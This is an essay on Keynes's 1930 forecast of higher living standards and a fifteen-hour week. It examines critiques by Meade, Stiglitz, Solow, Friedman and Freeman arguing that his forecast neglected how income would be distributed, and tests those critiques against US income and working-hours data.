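# Keynes's forecast of leisure and the critics who asked who would gain it

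## What Keynes wrote about leisure and distribution, 1919 to 1936

In October 1930, a year into the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, a short essay about life a century later. People still quote two of its ideas, that living standards in the leading economies would rise between four and eight times within a hundred years, and that people that rich might settle for a fifteen-hour working week. Incomes have since grown at least as fast as Keynes supposed, but working hours have fallen much less than he suggested. One explanation for the gap concerns distribution, meaning how total income or wealth is divided among people, or between workers and the owners of capital. Joseph Stiglitz, Robert Solow and other economists argue that Keynes neglected it.

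Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928 to small societies, including the Essay Society of Winchester College (an English boarding school) and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge. He expanded his notes into a lecture for Madrid in June 1930, and the *Nation and Athenaeum* printed the result in two parts that October. His optimism therefore predated the slump. He kept it in the published version, telling readers that they were suffering from growing pains, not old age.

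### The forecast and its arithmetic

Keynes thought that the average person's standard of life in the civilised world had never more than doubled between about 2000 BC and 1700. Then capital began to accumulate, many inventions followed, and the average standard of life in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold even though the population grew much larger. Keynes projected both trends forward. He calculated that capital growing at 2 percent a year would multiply seven and a half times in a century, and he estimated that technical efficiency in Europe was growing by more than 1 percent a year. He predicted a standard of life "between four and eight times as high", without combining these figures in a formula, and added that a far greater gain was possible.

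Such a forecast relies on compound growth, in which a quantity that grows at a yearly rate g is multiplied by (1 + g)¹⁰⁰ over a hundred years. *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), edited by Lorenzo Pecchi and Gustavo Piga, collected replies to the essay from well-known economists. One of them, Fabrizio Zilibotti, calculated that an eightfold rise needs a rate of about 2.1 percent. A fourfold rise needs only 1.4 percent. Neither rate looks high now, since Zilibotti found that income per head grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2000, a population-weighted average over as many as 127 countries. That is enough for a fourfold rise in fifty years.

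Keynes also attributed part of the distress of 1930 to rapid progress. He wrote that within his own lifetime, all farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the accustomed human effort. Meanwhile, workers were suffering from what he called technological unemployment, the loss of jobs when labour-saving methods spread faster than new uses for labour. He called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and did not say who would support the displaced workers until it passed. Pecchi and Piga doubt that he fully believed in the idea, since he never mentioned it in later writings. Technological unemployment is the only case in the essay where progress deprives some people of their living, but even there Keynes did not ask what would happen to wages, which the essay mentions only once, in an aside about France.

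Keynes distinguished two kinds of human need to explain why abundance would lead to leisure. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only because satisfying them makes them feel superior. Relative needs may have no limit, but he expected people to meet their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn to "non-economic purposes". He predicted that, if there were no important wars or increase in population, mankind would solve its economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, or at least come within sight of a solution, within a hundred years.

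Keynes mentioned the fifteen-hour week almost as an afterthought and did not derive it from his forecast of income. He worried that because people had evolved to work, they would be miserable without it, and he thought three hours a day would be enough to satisfy "the old Adam in most of us". Jörg Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, points out that the passage opens with the words "for many ages to come", and doubts that Keynes expected a fifteen-hour week to be the general norm by 2030. The wording supports Bibow's reading, since Keynes dated the rise in living standards but not the short week.

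Holding Keynes to both an eightfold rise in income and a fifteen-hour week by 2030 would require output per hour to grow by well over 2.1 percent a year. Income is output per hour multiplied by hours worked. If the normal week fell from 45 hours to fifteen while income rose eightfold, with the same proportion of people in work, output per hour would have to rise twenty-fourfold, or about 3.2 percent a year.

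### Why richer people might work less

Higher pay has two opposing effects on how much people work. The income effect is the tendency to work less when one is richer, because one can afford more free time. The substitution effect is the tendency to work more when an hour of work pays more, because free time then costs more in lost pay. If someone works 40 hours a week at £10 an hour and their rate doubles, they can earn the old £400 in 20 hours, but taking a four-hour afternoon off now costs them £80 in lost pay instead of £40. Zilibotti notes that, on textbook assumptions, either effect can be larger.

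In a simple model of working hours, a person with hourly wage w chooses hours h by weighing u(wh), the benefit of what the earnings buy, against v(h), the burden of the work. At the best choice, the reward for a little more work, w × u′(wh), equals the extra burden, v′(h). A higher wage raises w but lowers u′, the value of one more pound, because the person already has more pounds. Hours fall only if u′ drops by a larger proportion than w rises. When Keynes wrote that people would soon meet their absolute needs, he was in effect claiming that the value of another pound falls fast. Relative needs slow that fall, and Keynes admitted that they may be insatiable but went on as though they would not matter much.

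Recent history supported Keynes's forecast of more leisure. According to estimates that Zilibotti cites, the average worker on either side of the Atlantic worked nearly 30 percent fewer hours a year in 1930 than in 1870.

The income and substitution effects both depend on what a particular person receives, so the forecast of leisure depends on distribution. A worker whose pay stays the same gets no income effect when the national average doubles. The form of the gain also matters. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, two contributors to Pecchi and Piga's collection, argue that Keynes was wrong to predict the future from the English gentlemen of his day, because they lived on income from property. Rent and dividends arrive whether or not the owner works, so they bring an income effect and hardly any substitution effect, whereas a higher wage brings both. If Becker and Rayo are right, growth that reached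 ordinary people as dividends would free more of their time than the same growth in wages. Keynes did not consider who would own the capital whose growth he projected.

### Four passages on sharing

Keynes asked his readers to suppose that in a hundred years "we are all of us, on the average, eight times better off". The phrase combines a gain for everyone with a rise in the average, though the average can rise when only one person gains. If ten people have £100 each, and one of them goes to £7,100 while the other nine stay where they were, the average rises eightfold. Four other passages in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* come closer to addressing how the gains would be shared.

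Keynes limited the forecast to "progressive countries", which Pecchi and Piga take to mean Europe and North America. He did not keep to this limit, since in the sentence before he had written of mankind solving its economic problem. Bibow reads him more kindly, taking the progressive countries to be an "advance guard" that the others will follow later. But Keynes used that phrase for the wealthy classes "in any quarter of the world", when complaining of how badly they spent their freedom. He did not explain how poorer countries could catch up.

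Keynes came closest to a recommendation when he wrote that we shall "endeavour" to make the remaining work "as widely shared as possible", which implies effort and perhaps policy. But he wanted work to be shared for the sake of people's contentment, and he did not mention what a fifteen-hour job would pay. If two people split a thirty-hour job at an unchanged hourly rate, each earns half the wage, so work-sharing is painless only where hourly pay has already risen a great deal or people have some other income.

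Towards the end of the essay, Keynes described the change as gradual, with "ever larger and larger classes and groups of people" escaping economic necessity. He gave those who escaped early a duty to the rest, because it would remain reasonable to pursue economic ends for others after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. Bibow takes this as a prediction that altruism will spread. On distribution, Keynes assumed that more and more people would escape necessity, but he named nothing that would make this happen. He listed four things that govern the pace of progress: control of population, the avoidance of wars and civil dissensions, trust in science, and the rate at which capital accumulates. The list omits the division of the gains, unless one reads it into "civil dissensions".

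In the passage most relevant to the charge of neglect, Keynes allowed that customs and practices "affecting the distribution of wealth and of economic rewards and penalties" might be "distasteful and unjust". Society kept them, he argued, because they helped capital to accumulate, and it could drop them once accumulation mattered less. He deliberately postponed that change, writing that avarice and usury would have to be our gods for "at least another hundred years". Pecchi and Piga write of his "forgetfulness" about distribution, which seems the wrong word for someone who had noticed the injustice and judged that his generation should not yet remove it. They are more persuasive when they compare him with John Stuart Mill, who in 1848 also imagined an economy that had stopped accumulating. Mill wanted legislation in favour of "equality of fortunes" to go with it, whereas Keynes left open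 what should replace the unjust customs.

### Milanović, Morgan and the wider work

Keynes had set out the reasoning behind the postponement eleven years earlier in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), his attack on the Versailles treaty. He argued that unequal wealth made the growth of the nineteenth century possible, because the new rich invested their incomes instead of spending them. He called the arrangement a "double bluff", in which workers accepted a small share of output and capitalists could call the best part theirs on the understanding that they consumed very little of it. Marc Morgan (2025), in *Keynes's Vision of Inequality (And Why it Matters)*, uses the 1919 book as his first piece of evidence that Keynes thought seriously about distribution.

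Morgan was answering Branko Milanović, a specialist in income inequality who gave Keynes no chapter in his history of the subject, *Visions of Inequality* (2023). Milanović wrote in *Why not Keynes?* (2024) that he left Keynes out because Keynes was not interested in income distribution and treated it as fixed. His argument concerns the division of national income between the labour share, which pays for work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. Research on Britain in the first two decades of the twentieth century had found these shares roughly constant, a regularity economists named Bowley's law after the statistician Arthur Bowley. Milanović thinks Keynes accepted the law, or pretended to, and concluded that inequality between people was constant as well.

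There is good evidence that Keynes believed labour's share of income was stable, though it dates from 1939. In *Relative Movements of Real Wages and Output*, Keynes (1939) reported that British manual workers received 40.7 percent of national income in 1911 and 41.8 percent in 1935, and never more than 43.7 percent in the listed years between. The American figures for 1919 to 1934 stayed between 34.9 and 39.3 percent. He regarded this stability as one of the best-established facts in economic statistics and also as "a bit of a miracle", since he knew of no satisfactory explanation. Morgan interprets Keynes's call for further statistics as scepticism about fixed shares. This seems strained, because Keynes asked for statistics on hourly wages and profit per unit of output, and presented the stable share itself as undisputed. Morgan's objection that a constant labour share does not imply constant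 inequality among persons is more convincing, because pay can become more unequal among workers while their total share stays the same.

A stable labour share would have partly explained how workers would gain from the growth forecast in the 1930 essay. If workers as a group always receive the same fraction of output, then eight times the output per head brings them, on average, eight times the pay. Keynes did not use this argument in the essay, and nine months earlier he had published something close to the opposite. In "The Question of High Wages" (January 1930), which Morgan quotes at length, he imagined that everyone suddenly forgot the usual rates of pay and had to work them out afresh. He thought the old proportions between dividends, managers' salaries and the office boy's wage would not come back, because custom and past events had set them and there was "a large arbitrary element"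 in them. He nevertheless advised against a general push for higher wages, since lenders could move their money to other countries on the same monetary standard. He preferred to redistribute income through progressive income taxes that would pay for pensions, health, education, housing and family allowances.

Milanović's more serious criticism concerns *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), in which Keynes traced mass unemployment to insufficient spending. Milanović counts fourteen influences on consumption in the book, none of them distribution, and concludes that distribution plays "absolutely no role at all". Yet moving one dollar from a rich person who would spend 50 cents of it to a poor person who would spend 95 raises total spending by 45 cents, with no increase in government expenditure. Milanović suspects that Keynes saw this remedy and avoided it as politically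 risky.

That conclusion is too strong. Fiscal policy is one of the fourteen influences, and Morgan shows that under that heading Keynes wrote that taxation has a greater effect on consumption when governments use it to make incomes more equal. In the final chapter, Keynes named the "arbitrary and inequitable distribution of wealth and incomes" as one of the economy's two outstanding faults. Morgan concedes that Keynes never built a full theory of inequality, and that Milanović was probably right to exclude him by the criteria of *Visions of Inequality*. Milanović is right that Keynes had no worked-out account of what makes incomes more or less equal, but wrong that he did not care.

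Morgan's evidence from Keynes's writings of 1919 and January 1930 makes it unlikely that he left wages, taxes and ownership out of his 1930 essay through indifference, but it does not add them to the forecast. The General Theory damages the forecast, because the case for waiting a hundred years was that inequality feeds accumulation, and by 1936 Keynes had largely given that up. He now held that, short of full employment, too little consumption holds back the growth of capital, so redistribution might speed it. This removed "one of the chief social justifications of great inequality of wealth", and on that view the unjust customs of 1930 did not need to last another century. But he kept part of the old timetable. In a 1943 note that Morgan cites, he still tied a redistribution of the national wealth to the day when outlets for new investment ran short.

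Morgan also suggests that the abundance Keynes foresaw requires full employment, which in turn requires enough consumption and hence less inequality. This would give the essay a reason to expect wider sharing, but the argument dates from 1936. In 1930, as Bibow observes, Keynes still regarded slumps as temporary setbacks and did not yet fear that they could prevent abundance. The essay itself gives no reason why a typical worker's income should keep pace with the average, and unless it does, the income effect cannot give that worker the promised leisure.

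## Meade, Stiglitz and Solow on who would receive the gains, 1960s to 2008

Keynes left open what would happen if a typical worker's income failed to keep pace with the average. The British economist James Meade took up that case in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He wrote that people discussing automation usually asked what everyone would do with their leisure once an hour or two of work a day met all their wants. He thought the harder question was what people would do if "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners", leaving most workers relatively or even absolutely worse off.

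### Meade on automation and wages

Meade started from the fact that a wage is both a worker's income and a cost that employers weigh when deciding how much labour to use. An efficient wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from a little more work. But the income available per person depends on the average product, total output divided by the number of workers. Suppose ten workers and their machines produce 100 units, and nine workers with the same machines would produce 98. The average product is ten and the marginal product only two. If employers pay everyone the marginal product, wages total 20 units and the owners of the machines keep 80.

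Meade had studied a similar problem in Mauritius, a sugar-growing island whose workforce was about to grow by half in fifteen years. In an economy with so many workers that one more added nothing to output, the efficient wage would be zero, and a few "sugar barons" would receive nearly everything. He feared that automation might turn an industrial country into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius".

Meade thought the efficient wage could fall outright, but only if the new machines needed fewer workers than became available as the labour force grew and old machines wore out. The surplus workers would have to find jobs on obsolete machinery or in personal service, at whatever pay made them worth hiring. In a milder case, wages would rise, but by less than output per head. Meade called the extreme case the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise. A few immensely rich people would own the machines, a small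 workforce would run them, and many of the rest would be butlers, footmen and kitchen maids.

In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman contrasts Meade's picture with Keynes's, and updates the servants to gardeners, swimming pool attendants, personal trainers and home nurses. He points out that Keynes expected a reduced need for labour to shorten everyone's working week, whereas Meade expected it to reduce the proportion of people working in the automated industries. Friedman also asks what would keep wages high in Keynes's version once employers needed so little labour, which Keynes does not explain in his essay.

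Meade worked out how much the labour share would affect the distribution of income in Britain, where the wealthiest 5 percent owned 75 percent of personal property in 1960. He calculated a group's share of all personal income as i = p(1 − q) + lq, where q is the proportion of personal income that comes from work, p is the group's share of property income, and l is its share of earnings. In 1959, the 5 percent with the highest incomes received 66 percent of property income and 17 percent of earnings. If q was 85 percent, roughly his estimate for Britain, they received 24 percent of all income. If automation lowered q to 75 percent, they would receive 29 percent.

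The same formula shows why Meade cared so much about ownership. If q fell to 25 percent, the top group's share would reach 54 percent. But if everyone owned the same amount of property, p would be only 5 percent, and the fall in q from 85 to 25 percent would cut the group's share from 15 percent to 8. Automation would then make incomes more equal, provided the distribution of earnings did not change.

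### Stiglitz on poverty and stagnant pay

In his chapter of Pecchi and Piga's collection, the American economist Joseph Stiglitz called distribution the key issue, one to which Keynes "repeatedly paid insufficient attention". He first calculated that dividing world output of $48 trillion a year equally among about six and a half billion people would give each about $7,000, enough to bring everyone out of poverty. Yet about half the world lived on less than two dollars a day. The calculation assumes that output would stay the same however people divided it, which is doubtful, but it supports his point that growth alone had not solved the economic problem. It has little bearing on working hours in the rich countries, the ones Keynes's forecast covered.

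Stiglitz wrote that median wages for American men in their thirties were lower in 2004 than in 1974. If so, the median man in that group had no pay rise to convert into free time. His source, Sawhill and Morton's *Economic Mobility* (2007), measured median personal income, which fell from $40,210 to $35,010 after adjustment for inflation. Personal income depends on hours worked as well as hourly pay, so the figures do not establish that hourly pay fell.

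These men's families did somewhat better. Sawhill and Morton found that the families' median income rose by 9 percent over the same thirty years, mainly because more women took jobs. According to the Brookings Institution (2016), the median income of women in their thirties rose from about $5,700 to $20,000. Many families gained income by doing more paid work, which may reflect pressure on men's pay, better opportunities for women, or both. Stiglitz noted that lower barriers to women's employment widen a household's choices, and that one would normally expect such a household to take more leisure.

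### Stiglitz's other explanations for long hours

Stiglitz spends one paragraph of his chapter on stagnant pay and much more of the chapter on why people might work long hours even when their pay rises.

One possibility is that people care how their consumption compares with their neighbours', the relative needs that Keynes had played down. Suppose everyone earns the same wage w, works L hours and consumes wL. An extra hour raises one person's consumption by w, which is w/(wL), or 1/L, of what the neighbours consume, so the wage cancels out. Someone working 40 hours gains 2.5 percent on the neighbours by working one more, whether the wage is £10 an hour or £80. If people care only about relative consumption and leisure, an eightfold rise in everyone's wage leaves their hours unchanged and makes nobody better off.

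Stiglitz suggests that inequality could strengthen this rivalry, because the rich set the aspirations of everyone else. Inequality would then lengthen working hours in a second way. But this implies that poorer Americans should work especially long hours compared with similar Europeans, and he admits in an endnote that the difference is largest among Americans with higher incomes. He replies that people at the bottom may have given up trying to keep up. That is possible, but a theory in which inequality can make poorer people either work more or give up is hard to test.

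Hours could also stay long because people fail to coordinate their time off. If a husband and wife each take one day off at random in a month with 21 working days, they have a one in 21 chance of choosing the same day. Each might gladly give up a day's pay for a day together but not for a day alone. Stiglitz notes that many European countries deal with this by having everyone go on holiday at the same time.

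Lastly, he argues that experience and advertising shape what people want. People get better at enjoying whatever they do often, so a society that spends its early gains on goods may come to value goods more and leisure less. Firms reinforce the habit by advertising what they can sell at a profit, but nobody profits much from advertising old music and art that anyone may copy. All of these explanations could hold even if pay were rising. If they account for most of the long hours, dividing the gains more equally would not by itself bring Keynes's short week.

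### Unequal pay and average hours

In an appendix, Stiglitz examined how unequal wages affect average hours. In his model, a person chooses hours of work L to make ln(wL + I) + a ln(L* − L) as large as possible. The hourly wage is w, unearned income is I, the hours available are L*, and a is the weight the person puts on leisure. The logarithms, written ln, mean that each extra unit of income or leisure matters less than the one before. At the best choice, the benefit of the income from a little more work, w/(wL + I), equals the cost of the lost leisure, a/(L* − L). Solving for L gives

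L = (wL* − aI) / ((1 + a)w).

With L* = 100, a = 1.5 and I = 10, this becomes L = 40 − 6/w. Two people who each earn a wage of 1 work 34 hours each. If one wage falls to 0.5 and the other rises to 1.5, the average wage stays the same, but they now work 28 and 36 hours, an average of 32. In this model, wider pay gaps lower average hours, but they would have to raise them for unequal pay to explain long hours.

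The data Stiglitz cites point the other way. He reports that Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote (2005), in *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe*, found that longer average hours were associated with a higher Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This does not prove that inequality causes long hours, and Alesina and colleagues attribute most of the gap in hours between America and Europe to labour-market regulations that unions promoted. Stiglitz concludes that economic theory does not clearly predict whether greater inequality raises or lowers average leisure.

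His result also depends on which kind of income is unequal. Without unearned income, everyone in the example works 40 hours at any wage, so pay gaps have no effect. If ten people each have a wage of 1 and share unearned income of 100 equally, they all work 34 hours. If one person receives all of it, that person stops working, the other nine work 40 hours, and the average rises to 36. In the model, unequal wages shorten average hours when people have unearned income, but a sufficiently unequal distribution of property lengthens them. Anyone who argues that inequality keeps people at work therefore has to specify whether they mean inequality of pay or of property.

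### Solow and the elasticity of substitution

Robert Solow, an American economist known for his theory of growth, was concerned mainly with property income. In "Whose Grandchildren?", his chapter of Pecchi and Piga's collection, he called Keynes's "utter lack of interest in distributional matters" a serious flaw. Keynes's other writings show an interest in distribution, but Solow was right that the forecast neglected it. As an economy grows, the division of income between wages and profits depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one and capital grows faster than the workforce, capital's share of income keeps rising.

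Solow gave no figures, but a standard production function can illustrate his argument. Let output per worker be y = (⅓k^r + ⅔)^(1/r), where k is capital per worker, r = (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At the start k = 1, and if under competition capital and labour earn their marginal products, owners receive one third of output. The ratio of capital income to wages is ½ × k^r. Suppose k rises to 8, slightly more than the growth in capital that Keynes projected over a century. If σ = 1.5, then r = ⅓, and since the cube root of 8 is 2, the ratio doubles from ½ to 1, so owners and workers each receive half of output.

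| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after the eightfold rise | Wage, compared with the start | Capital income, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.0 times | 0.25 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 80% | unchanged | 8.0 times |

Wages rise in every case except the last, in which machines can do any job. Solow called that case "the common scare about universal robots". At an elasticity of 1.5, wages rise almost as much as at 1, although the owners do far better. A high elasticity would therefore make society more unequal, but workers could still receive the higher pay that might lead them to work less. The table leaves out technical progress, which could raise wages further or, if it saved enough labour, reduce them.

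That possibility separates Solow's argument from Meade's. Meade thought automation might lower the elasticity because each machine might need a fixed crew. But a low elasticity favours workers when capital becomes abundant, as the first row of the table shows. Wages would collapse as Meade feared only if inventions cut the number of workers per machine faster than investment added machines. Solow's argument required only plentiful capital that could easily replace labour, but this would lower the labour share rather than wages.

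Solow had another reason to expect a small labour share in the world Keynes imagined. If people had nearly everything they wanted and worked fifteen hours a week just to keep busy, another hour of labour would add little of value, so wages might make up only a small part of output. He conceded that this was "all imagining". The argument is also less convincing than the one from substitution, because in such a world another machine would add little of value too.

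### Spreading the ownership of capital

Solow argued that "the ownership of capital will have to be democratized" so that everyone has an adequate claim to the income from it. He mentioned compulsory saving, a universal dividend and larger pension funds. He also remarked that the problem had not received much thought, although Meade had devoted most of a book to it in 1964.

Meade had first considered whether unions or a minimum wage could protect workers. He thought that high wages in some jobs would leave more people competing for the rest, and that high wages everywhere would cause unemployment. A legal limit on hours could spread the remaining work, much as Keynes had hoped, but Meade called this "unemployment-sharing". It would stop people from working as much as they wished and from providing services that other workers wanted to buy. Taxing the rich to support the poor would avoid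 that waste. But if most income went to property, tax rates would have to be very high, which would discourage work, saving and risk-taking. The owners would also keep their independence and bargaining power, because they could live on their property for a time while people without any had to keep earning.

Meade preferred to combine a "property-owning democracy", where no citizen owns too much or too little, with more public ownership, whose profits could pay everyone an equal social dividend. Wages could then be as low as efficiency required without making anyone poor. Work would become "rather more a matter of personal choice". Employers would have to pay very well for unpleasant jobs, and people could act, dance or paint for customers of their own social standing instead of depending on rich patrons.

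Meade's property-owning democracy comes close to the life Keynes predicted, and Stiglitz's formula helps to explain why. In the earlier example, at a wage of 1, a person cuts their week from 34 hours to 15 if their unearned income rises from 10 to about 42, which is then nearly three quarters of their total income. If instead their wage rises eightfold and their unearned income stays at 10, they work about 39 hours. The numbers depend on the person's preferences, but the contrast fits Becker and Rayo's point about property income.

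Meade did not expect equal ownership to arise or last on its own, because large fortunes earned higher returns than small ones and the rich tended to marry each other. He proposed an annual tax on wealth, and a tax on gifts and inheritances that would rise with the total each person had received over a lifetime. He also wanted schemes to help small savers and a budget surplus to build up public property. British public bodies then managed about 42 percent of the nation's property but owed more than that share was worth. His programme included measures to lower the birth rate of low earners relative to high earners, which he openly defended as eugenics. He worried that if only one country adopted such reforms, able people might leave it.

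In *Stray Thoughts*, a later essay about the century to 2113, Solow returned to the question with evidence that labour's share had fallen. Since 1960, American output per hour outside farming had risen 2.82-fold but real hourly compensation only 1.94-fold. Labour's share of personal income had fallen from 72.1 percent to 63.7 percent in 2009, a loss of roughly $1 trillion a year. He listed possible causes, including easier substitution, monopoly power and weaker unions, without choosing among them. A shift of this size cannot explain why the median income of men in their thirties fell while average compensation rose so much. Wider gaps among workers, or fewer hours of paid work for some men, must explain much of that.

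Solow still found it easy to believe that much higher incomes would shorten the American work year, but he had become less hopeful about spreading the ownership of capital. He again proposed that ordinary people draw more of their income from capital, through funded pensions and mutual funds that the state would build up for them. But he thought that "we are not good at large-scale redistribution of income", saw no sign of improvement, and called his proposal "a fantasy".

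## Whose working hours fell, and whether inequality explains it

Like Solow, Friedman expects much higher incomes to shorten working hours, and he argues that the fifteen-hour week never came because most families never received such incomes. Richard Freeman, an American labour economist, also blames inequality, but he argues in his chapter of Pecchi and Piga's collection that wide gaps in pay reward people for working longer. If slow income growth were the whole explanation, the people whose pay rose most should have cut their hours most, whereas Freeman would expect many of them to have worked more.

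### Stagnant family incomes

Friedman's argument starts from the observation that American working hours stopped falling at around the time that growth in family incomes and wages slowed. The full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and the average week was just under 39 hours in 1970. The average week was 38.5 hours in 2012, the same as in 1980. Median family income grew by 2.8 percent a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but was down to $20.13 by 2013.

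Friedman uses the same timing against a rival explanation, that people stopped wanting shorter hours because work became more pleasant. Farmers and farm labourers made up nearly half of the American workforce in 1870 and make up about 1 percent today, while more than a third of workers are now professionals or managers. But this shift began long before the 1970s and was too gradual to explain why hours suddenly stopped falling. This is a good objection, though two trends that turn at about the same time in one country are not strong evidence that one caused the other.

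He also concedes that slow growth should still have brought a little more leisure. To explain why it did not, he adds habit, comparison with neighbours, and goods that become necessary once most people have them. In 1930, nearly half of American households had a telephone, but people could manage without one. Today, a person without a phone is cut off, so part of any small rise in income is spent on keeping up.

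### Family incomes up to 2025

Friedman's income figures end in 2012, just before a recovery. Median family income in 2025 dollars was $73,000 in 1973, $84,260 in 2012 and $110,500 in 2025, according to FRED's *Real Median Family Income in the United States*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from Census data. The growth rates below come from that series and from FRED's *Real Mean Family Income in the United States*, which gives the average. Both series begin in 1953.

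| Period | Growth of median family income, per year | Growth of mean family income, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1973 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1973–2012 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2012–2025 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Since 2012, median income has grown at about the rate that would produce an eightfold rise in a century, though most of that growth came before the pandemic. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) reports a median of $87,460 for households, including people living alone. Rugaber (2026), in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way*, notes that this was only 2.5 percent higher than in 2019, after a rise of 19 percent in the previous six years. If Friedman is right, a long return to faster growth should start to shorten the working week again, but his figures for hours stop too early to test this.

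The table also shows that inequality was not the main reason growth in the median slowed after 1973, since growth in the mean slowed almost as much. If the median had kept pace with the mean from 1973, it would have reached about $134,800 in 2025. A family on that income could have worked 18 percent less and still had the actual median of $110,500, assuming all its income came from work. That would cut a 38.5-hour week to about 32 hours, or roughly four days.

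The estimate may be too low, because surveys tend to miss some income at the very top. Friedman compares the median with output per head, which grew faster than mean family income. But part of that difference reflects output that nobody could have exchanged for shorter hours, not inequality. By his own figures, replacing worn-out and obsolete capital took slightly less than 10 percent of American output in 1929 and just under 16 percent in 2013, and military spending took about another 4 percent.

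### Taxes, benefits and prices

Economists also disagree about how much inequality in American living standards has grown. The main figures in the Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* measure income before tax and leave out benefits in kind such as food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These benefits also matter for leisure, because a family that no longer pays for a doctor can afford to earn less. Friedman accepts that Medicaid costs far more than it did, but doubts that its recipients feel better off merely because their treatment has become more expensive.

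Comparing what people spend is one way to avoid the problem. According to Friedman, some studies of reported spending found that inequality of consumption had grown less than inequality of income. Later research concluded that people had reported their spending inaccurately, and that the two had moved much more closely together. The choice of price index makes less difference here. The Census Bureau now adjusts for inflation since 2000 with an index that allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods. For 1973 to 2012, the period Friedman used, the current series shows growth of 0.4 percent a year, compared with his 0.3 percent. Families have also become smaller. When he adjusted for this, growth after 1973 implied a 1.5-fold rise over a century instead of 1.3-fold.

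Recent figures still show high incomes growing faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from Census data that between 2009 and 2024 household income rose by nearly 30 percent near the top, 20 percent in the middle and nearly 17 percent near the bottom. Rugaber writes that in 2025 the top tenth had slightly more than 13 times the income of the poorest tenth, up from 12.7 times a year earlier but below the record of 13.5 in 2021. Equitable Growth (2026), an American research organisation, found a similar pattern in a more comprehensive official measure, with incomes in the poorest fifth of households growing by 1.5 percent in 2025, against 2.1 percent overall.

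### Pay gaps as a reason to work longer

Freeman's argument depends on people being able to move up to better-paid jobs. Stiglitz's model of unequal wages held each person's wage fixed, but in many jobs long hours improve the chance of promotion. Suppose that five extra hours a week, or 250 a year, raise someone's chance of promotion by ten percentage points. If the better job pays £10,000 more, the extra work is worth £1,000 on average, or £4 an hour, counting only the first year's rise. If it pays £40,000 more, the same work is worth £16 an hour. The wider gap strengthens the substitution effect even though the person's current wage has not changed.

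Freeman reports that people work longer in rich countries with more inequality, and that Americans work longer in occupations where pay is more unequal. He also points to the 10.2 million American workers who did unpaid work at home in 2004 on top of their paid jobs, averaging 6.8 hours. They may have hoped for promotion or wanted to avoid losing their jobs. These findings fit his argument but do not establish that inequality lengthens hours. Ambitious people may choose occupations with large rewards at the top, and when well-paid people work longer, their extra hours make earnings less equal.

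Freeman recognises that not everyone works long hours to win a prize. In 2006, the German union IG Metall agreed to lengthen the working week at Volkswagen from 29 hours to 33 or 34 without extra pay, in return for a promise to invest in German plants. Those workers gave up leisure because production might otherwise have moved abroad.

### From the idle rich to the busy well-paid

In the 1890s, the lowest-paid American workers worked longer days than the best-paid, but by 1991 they worked shorter ones. Costa (1998), in *The Wage and the Length of the Work Day*, compared hours at different levels of pay over this period. NBER's summary of this research, *Shorter Hours Raise Living Standard of the Poor* (1998), reports that in the 1890s the lowest-paid tenth worked nearly 11 hours a day and the best-paid tenth almost 9. The difference was small by 1973, and in 1991 the lowest-paid worked about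 7.5 hours and the best-paid about 8.5.

This reversal counts against stagnant pay as a complete explanation, because the best-paid could most easily afford to work less. The reversal fits Freeman's argument better, but only for the years after 1973, and most of the change had happened by then, before the long rise in inequality. Costa attributes the reversal to a change in how workers respond to pay. Between 1890 and 1919, real wages rose by 43 percent and the working day fell from ten hours to eight, but by the late twentieth century a higher wage no longer led people to work less. She also calculated that differences in hours accounted for 26 percent of the earnings inequality between the top and bottom tenths of men from 1973 to 1991, which supports the suspicion that long hours partly cause unequal earnings.

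Education is another way to compare people with different prospects. Stiglitz cites figures showing that more and less educated American men worked about the same hours in 1965, but that by 2003 the more educated worked some 15 percent more. Aguiar and Hurst (2008), in *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, studied the same period using time diaries, in which people report everything they did the previous day. Their sample covered adults aged 21 to 65 who were neither students nor retired. They counted sleeping and eating as leisure, along with activities such as television, sport and seeing friends, which makes their weekly totals for men large.

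| Men's schooling | Leisure in 1965, hours a week | 1985 | 2003–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 years | 104 | about 105 | 113 |
| 12 years | 101 | 107 | 108 |
| 16 years or more | 102 | 106 | just under 100 |

After 1985, the wages of educated workers rose relative to other workers' wages, yet educated men lost leisure and the least educated gained it. If pay growth alone determined who could take free time, the opposite should have happened.

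But much of the extra leisure among less educated men came from not having a job. Among men with no more than 12 years of schooling, the proportion in work fell from 89 percent in 1985 to 83 percent in 2003–05, while among more educated men it fell only from 94 to 92 percent. Aguiar and Hurst attribute two thirds of the less educated men's gain in leisure to such changes in employment. Some of these men may have preferred not to work, but others were unemployed or disabled, which is not the leisure Keynes hoped for. Freeman cites surveys in which unemployment makes people unhappier than low income does.

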